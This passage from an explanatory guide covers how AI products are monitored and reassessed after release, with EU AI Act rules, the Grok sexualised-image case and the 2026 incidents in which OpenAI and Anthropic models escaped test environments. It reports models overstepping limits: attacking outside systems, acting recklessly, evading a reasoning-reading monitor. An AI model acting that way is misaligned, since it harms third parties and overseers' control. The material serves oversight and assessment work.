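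Small firms can also share the work. Ten companies with similar tools could each check 60 outputs of the same model and pool the results, although each would still have to test its own instructions, filters and data. A trade association could ask the developer one set of questions on behalf of them all.

In the EU, a builder can cite the developer's duty to supply documentation, where that duty applies. Article 89 of the AI Act also gives builders the right to complain to the AI Office about an infringement. A complaint may take months, though, and the firm must decide what to do with its product in the meantime. If the missing answer concerns a risk the firm can neither test nor contain, it should choose a different model, even one that scores slightly worse on the firm's own 600 checks.

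## Checking again after release

The council released its housing benefit chatbot after a pilot of 600 conversations. Tenants now have about 40,000 conversations with it each month. An error that occurs once in 10,000 conversations had about a 6 per cent chance of appearing in the pilot, but will now occur about four times a month. Real use is therefore a much larger test than any the council could run, provided that someone checks the results. The chatbot also changes, so the pilot results may no longer apply after six months.

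### What should reopen an assessment

| Event | Example | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| A new model version | The developer replaces the model behind the API | All the product's tests, including those the old version passed |
| New tools or permissions | The chatbot can now open tenants' files | The threat model, leaks between accounts and hidden instructions |
| A new group of users | The council offers the chatbot to tenants who write in Arabic | Error rates in Arabic |
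| An incident or a near miss | A tenant misses a deadline after a wrong answer | The cause, and earlier conversations with the same error |
| A use nobody planned | Tenants ask how to fight an eviction | Whether to test that use or block it |

The EU Code has a similar list for developers of models with systemic risk. They must update their report to the AI Office when they have reasonable grounds to think that their case for release no longer holds. Those grounds can include a serious incident with another company's similar model or research that casts doubt on the original tests. A developer that deliberately changes its model must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. Developers must also send an update on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as a model that hasn't changed. A fixed date is useful for builders too, because a gradual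 shift in who uses a product may not include any single event that prompts a new check.

Repeating the full assessment for every version would be expensive. The Code lets developers reuse the parts that still apply and run lighter, automated tests at set points, then investigate further if the results are worrying. The council could keep 100 difficult questions with known answers and run them on each new version. This would catch old errors that return, but the council would also need a fresh sample of conversations to find new ones.

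### Ways of monitoring, and what they miss

User reports cost little and can reveal failures that nobody anticipated. But if the chatbot wrongly tells a tenant that she doesn't qualify, she may never learn of the mistake. People who ask for something harmful and get it have no reason to complain, and the person they harm may not be a user.

Incident databases let a builder learn from other companies' failures. They are poor evidence of how often failures happen, because they depend on what becomes public and may count one event twice. For example, the OECD has two entries for the same events, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) and *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026), both with summaries written by AI.

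Unlike complaints, a random sample of conversations gives an error rate, but it will usually miss rare failures. In 2026 Anthropic searched about 481 million records, mostly of its models' tests and training, for cases in which Claude had attacked real outside systems. It found seven runs. A random sample of a million records would have had about a 1.4 per cent chance of including any of them. Anthropic instead used software to pick out 9.2 million records with signs of internet access, and had Claude review those. A targeted search finds only the kinds of failure its designers look for, so a builder needs a random sample as well.

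Reading conversations also conflicts with users' privacy and with deleting prompts early. Privacy-preserving analysis reduces the conflict by recording patterns of use without showing staff the conversations. The council's software could label each conversation by topic, keep the weekly totals and delete the text. A jump in questions about eviction would then reveal an unplanned use, but the totals wouldn't show whether the answers were right. If the software hides topics with fewer than 100 users to protect their identities, it will also hide a dangerous use with 50 users.

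Developers that run their own models can also look for deliberate misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including fraud, surveillance and political influence. Such a report shows that this monitoring can work, but not how many operations the company missed.

### The EU Code's monitoring measure

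Measure 3.5 of the Code, in the text hosted by the Future of Life Institute, calls for developers to monitor each systemic risk after release and check whether it is still acceptable. It lists 11 example methods, including anonymous reporting channels, bug bounties, regular talks with affected people, and searches of public forums and known malware. Developers must take these into account but needn't use them all. A developer that sells its own product must also monitor the model inside it.

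The measure also gives outside researchers some rights. Unless a model counts as similarly safe or safer than one already assessed, the developer must give enough independent evaluators free access to its most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer may not train on their tests without permission or retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. These protections are valuable, but they don't give evaluators access to records of the model's use, so evaluators can test whether it would help a fraudster but can't find out how many it has helped.

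When a model is involved in a serious incident, the developer has to send a first report within a fixed time:

| Harm | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

The reporting deadline runs from when the developer becomes aware of the model's involvement in an incident, so a developer that looks less carefully may have less to report. The Code partly addresses this with instructions for developers to search police reports, news and social media, and to make reporting easy for builders and users. Even so, a regulator should ask how a developer looked for incidents before treating a low number of reports as good news.

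### Models that anyone can download

Most of these methods fail once a developer has published a model's weights, because the developer then has no conversations to sample, no accounts to close and no way to replace a faulty version. It can still search public forums and malware, invite reports, and ask companies that use the model to share what they find, but it will miss most private misuse.

Once a model's weights are published, any researcher can study it without the developer's permission. But a researcher who finds a dangerous fault can only warn people, since the published weights stay in circulation. A developer should therefore want stronger evidence before publishing weights than before offering the same model through an API. The Code suggests releasing in stages, starting with vetted users and widening access as monitoring results come in. The developer can then learn from real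 use while it can still withdraw the model.

### Grok and the images of real people

Elon Musk's social network X includes Grok, a chatbot made by xAI. In late 2025 and early 2026, users could get Grok to undress real people in photographs with a short written request. Some of those people were children.

The harm was foreseeable. The failure can be described as "the product undresses a person in a photograph", without mentioning the user or the purpose, so xAI could have tested for it before release on photographs of consenting adult volunteers. If Grok had complied with only one request in ten, 30 requests would have had a 96 per cent chance of revealing the problem.

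X also had a legal duty to look for such risks, because the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a risk. One of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or a related system.

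The problem came to light because Grok posted the images publicly on X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok posted in about 11 days. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, an AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, which suggests a total of about 3 million. The estimate of roughly 23,000 images of children corresponds to about 101 in the sample, so sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

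The larger figure, 3 million, depends more on the definition of a sexualised image than on sampling error. The definition included people in underwear or swimwear, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the CCDH did not examine the prompts or original photographs or establish who had consented. The New York Times (2026) separately made a more conservative estimate of 1.8 million sexualised images of women. A handful of determined attackers could not account for either figure.

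An assessor might not have predicted that so many people would use Grok this way, but monitoring should have caught it, because 3 million images in 11 days is more than 270,000 a day. A daily count of edits to photographs of people could have revealed the problem almost at once, while a monthly review would have been too slow.

X limited the feature to paying users on 8 and 9 January and restricted it further on 14 January. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that the separate Grok app still undressed people after that, so the restrictions on X had not protected people from the app. Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations. The European Commission's investigation was still open in December 2026.

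The case is weak evidence that testing before release doesn't work, because there is no public evidence that xAI tested for this harm and missed it. Vergnolle believes the company removed safeguards, or never built them, for speed, edginess and market value. If that is right, better tests would have changed little, because tests help only if the company acts on the results.

### The EU ban

Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. It also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban covers selling and using such systems, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual sales, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

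General image generators must also comply with the EU ban. Kitson (2026) explains in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that providers can put a system on the EU market only if it has adequate technical safeguards against creating the banned material, such as abuse detection. The word "adequate" doesn't set a maximum failure rate. By the rule of three, a filter that blocks all of 3,000 independent attempts to get round it could still let through up to 3,000 of 3 million similar requests. Providers therefore have to keep monitoring after the filter passes its tests, and test it again whenever the model changes.

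Enforcement of the EU's ban on AI nudification tools may be uneven at first. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament raised concerns that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing it (The Brussels Times, *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect*, 2026). Vergnolle asks whether the EU needed a new rule, given that it had not yet fully enforced the Digital Services Act against X. Under the ban, assessors no longer have to weigh the harm from these tools against a product's benefits.

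### Tests that reached real systems

The Grok images came from a product in public use, but in the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026, models entered other organisations' systems while the companies were still testing them. OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that its models already had internet access because of a misconfiguration that neither the company nor the partner that built the tests knew about. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access.

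Anthropic had run the models without some of their usual safeguards, which is reasonable only if nothing in the test can reach the outside world. That assumption was false, so the assessment of the test's safety was wrong. An assessor should list the assumptions behind a conclusion and check each one directly. Here, someone could have tried to open an outside website from the test machine before every run.

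Anthropic began its review because of OpenAI's disclosure, which shows that an incident at one company can lead another to reopen its assessment. It found three incidents within two days, the earliest from April. In August it found a fourth, from January, in records its first search had left out. The two affected organisations it had reached by July had not noticed anything.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had apparently believed the real systems were part of the exercise. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief, despite considerable evidence against it, and that they had acted recklessly. Its audits before release had found no sign of misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had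 no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real.

Monitoring also has gaps. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the old records, one type, which reads a model's reasoning, missed the most serious incident because it concluded from that reasoning that the environment was simulated. Another type, which blocks actions as they happen, caught such behaviour reliably. Cutting off internet access would not prevent every incident either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a British government test in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions on the internet after the testers had deliberately given it access.

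These incidents don't show how often a released product would behave this way. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack and more safeguards are in place. That is the company's own judgement, and Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

### California's claim that the harm was foreseeable

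On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

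OpenAI replied that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem. It said the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a challenge every major AI lab had identified, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). That may be a fair complaint about whom California chose to sue, but it does little to show that the harm was unforeseeable. An assessor should expect a risk that every lab recognises, although some labs recognised this one only after July.

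Much depends on how precisely someone has to foresee a harm. OpenAI could hardly have predicted the particular software flaw, since nobody had reported it, but it could have predicted that agents skilled at breaking into computers might find some way out. It could have planned for that by monitoring the test and cutting the connection at the first sign of escape. California still has to prove its allegations, but if the alleged warning signs existed, they would also have been a reason to stop and reassess before the attack.
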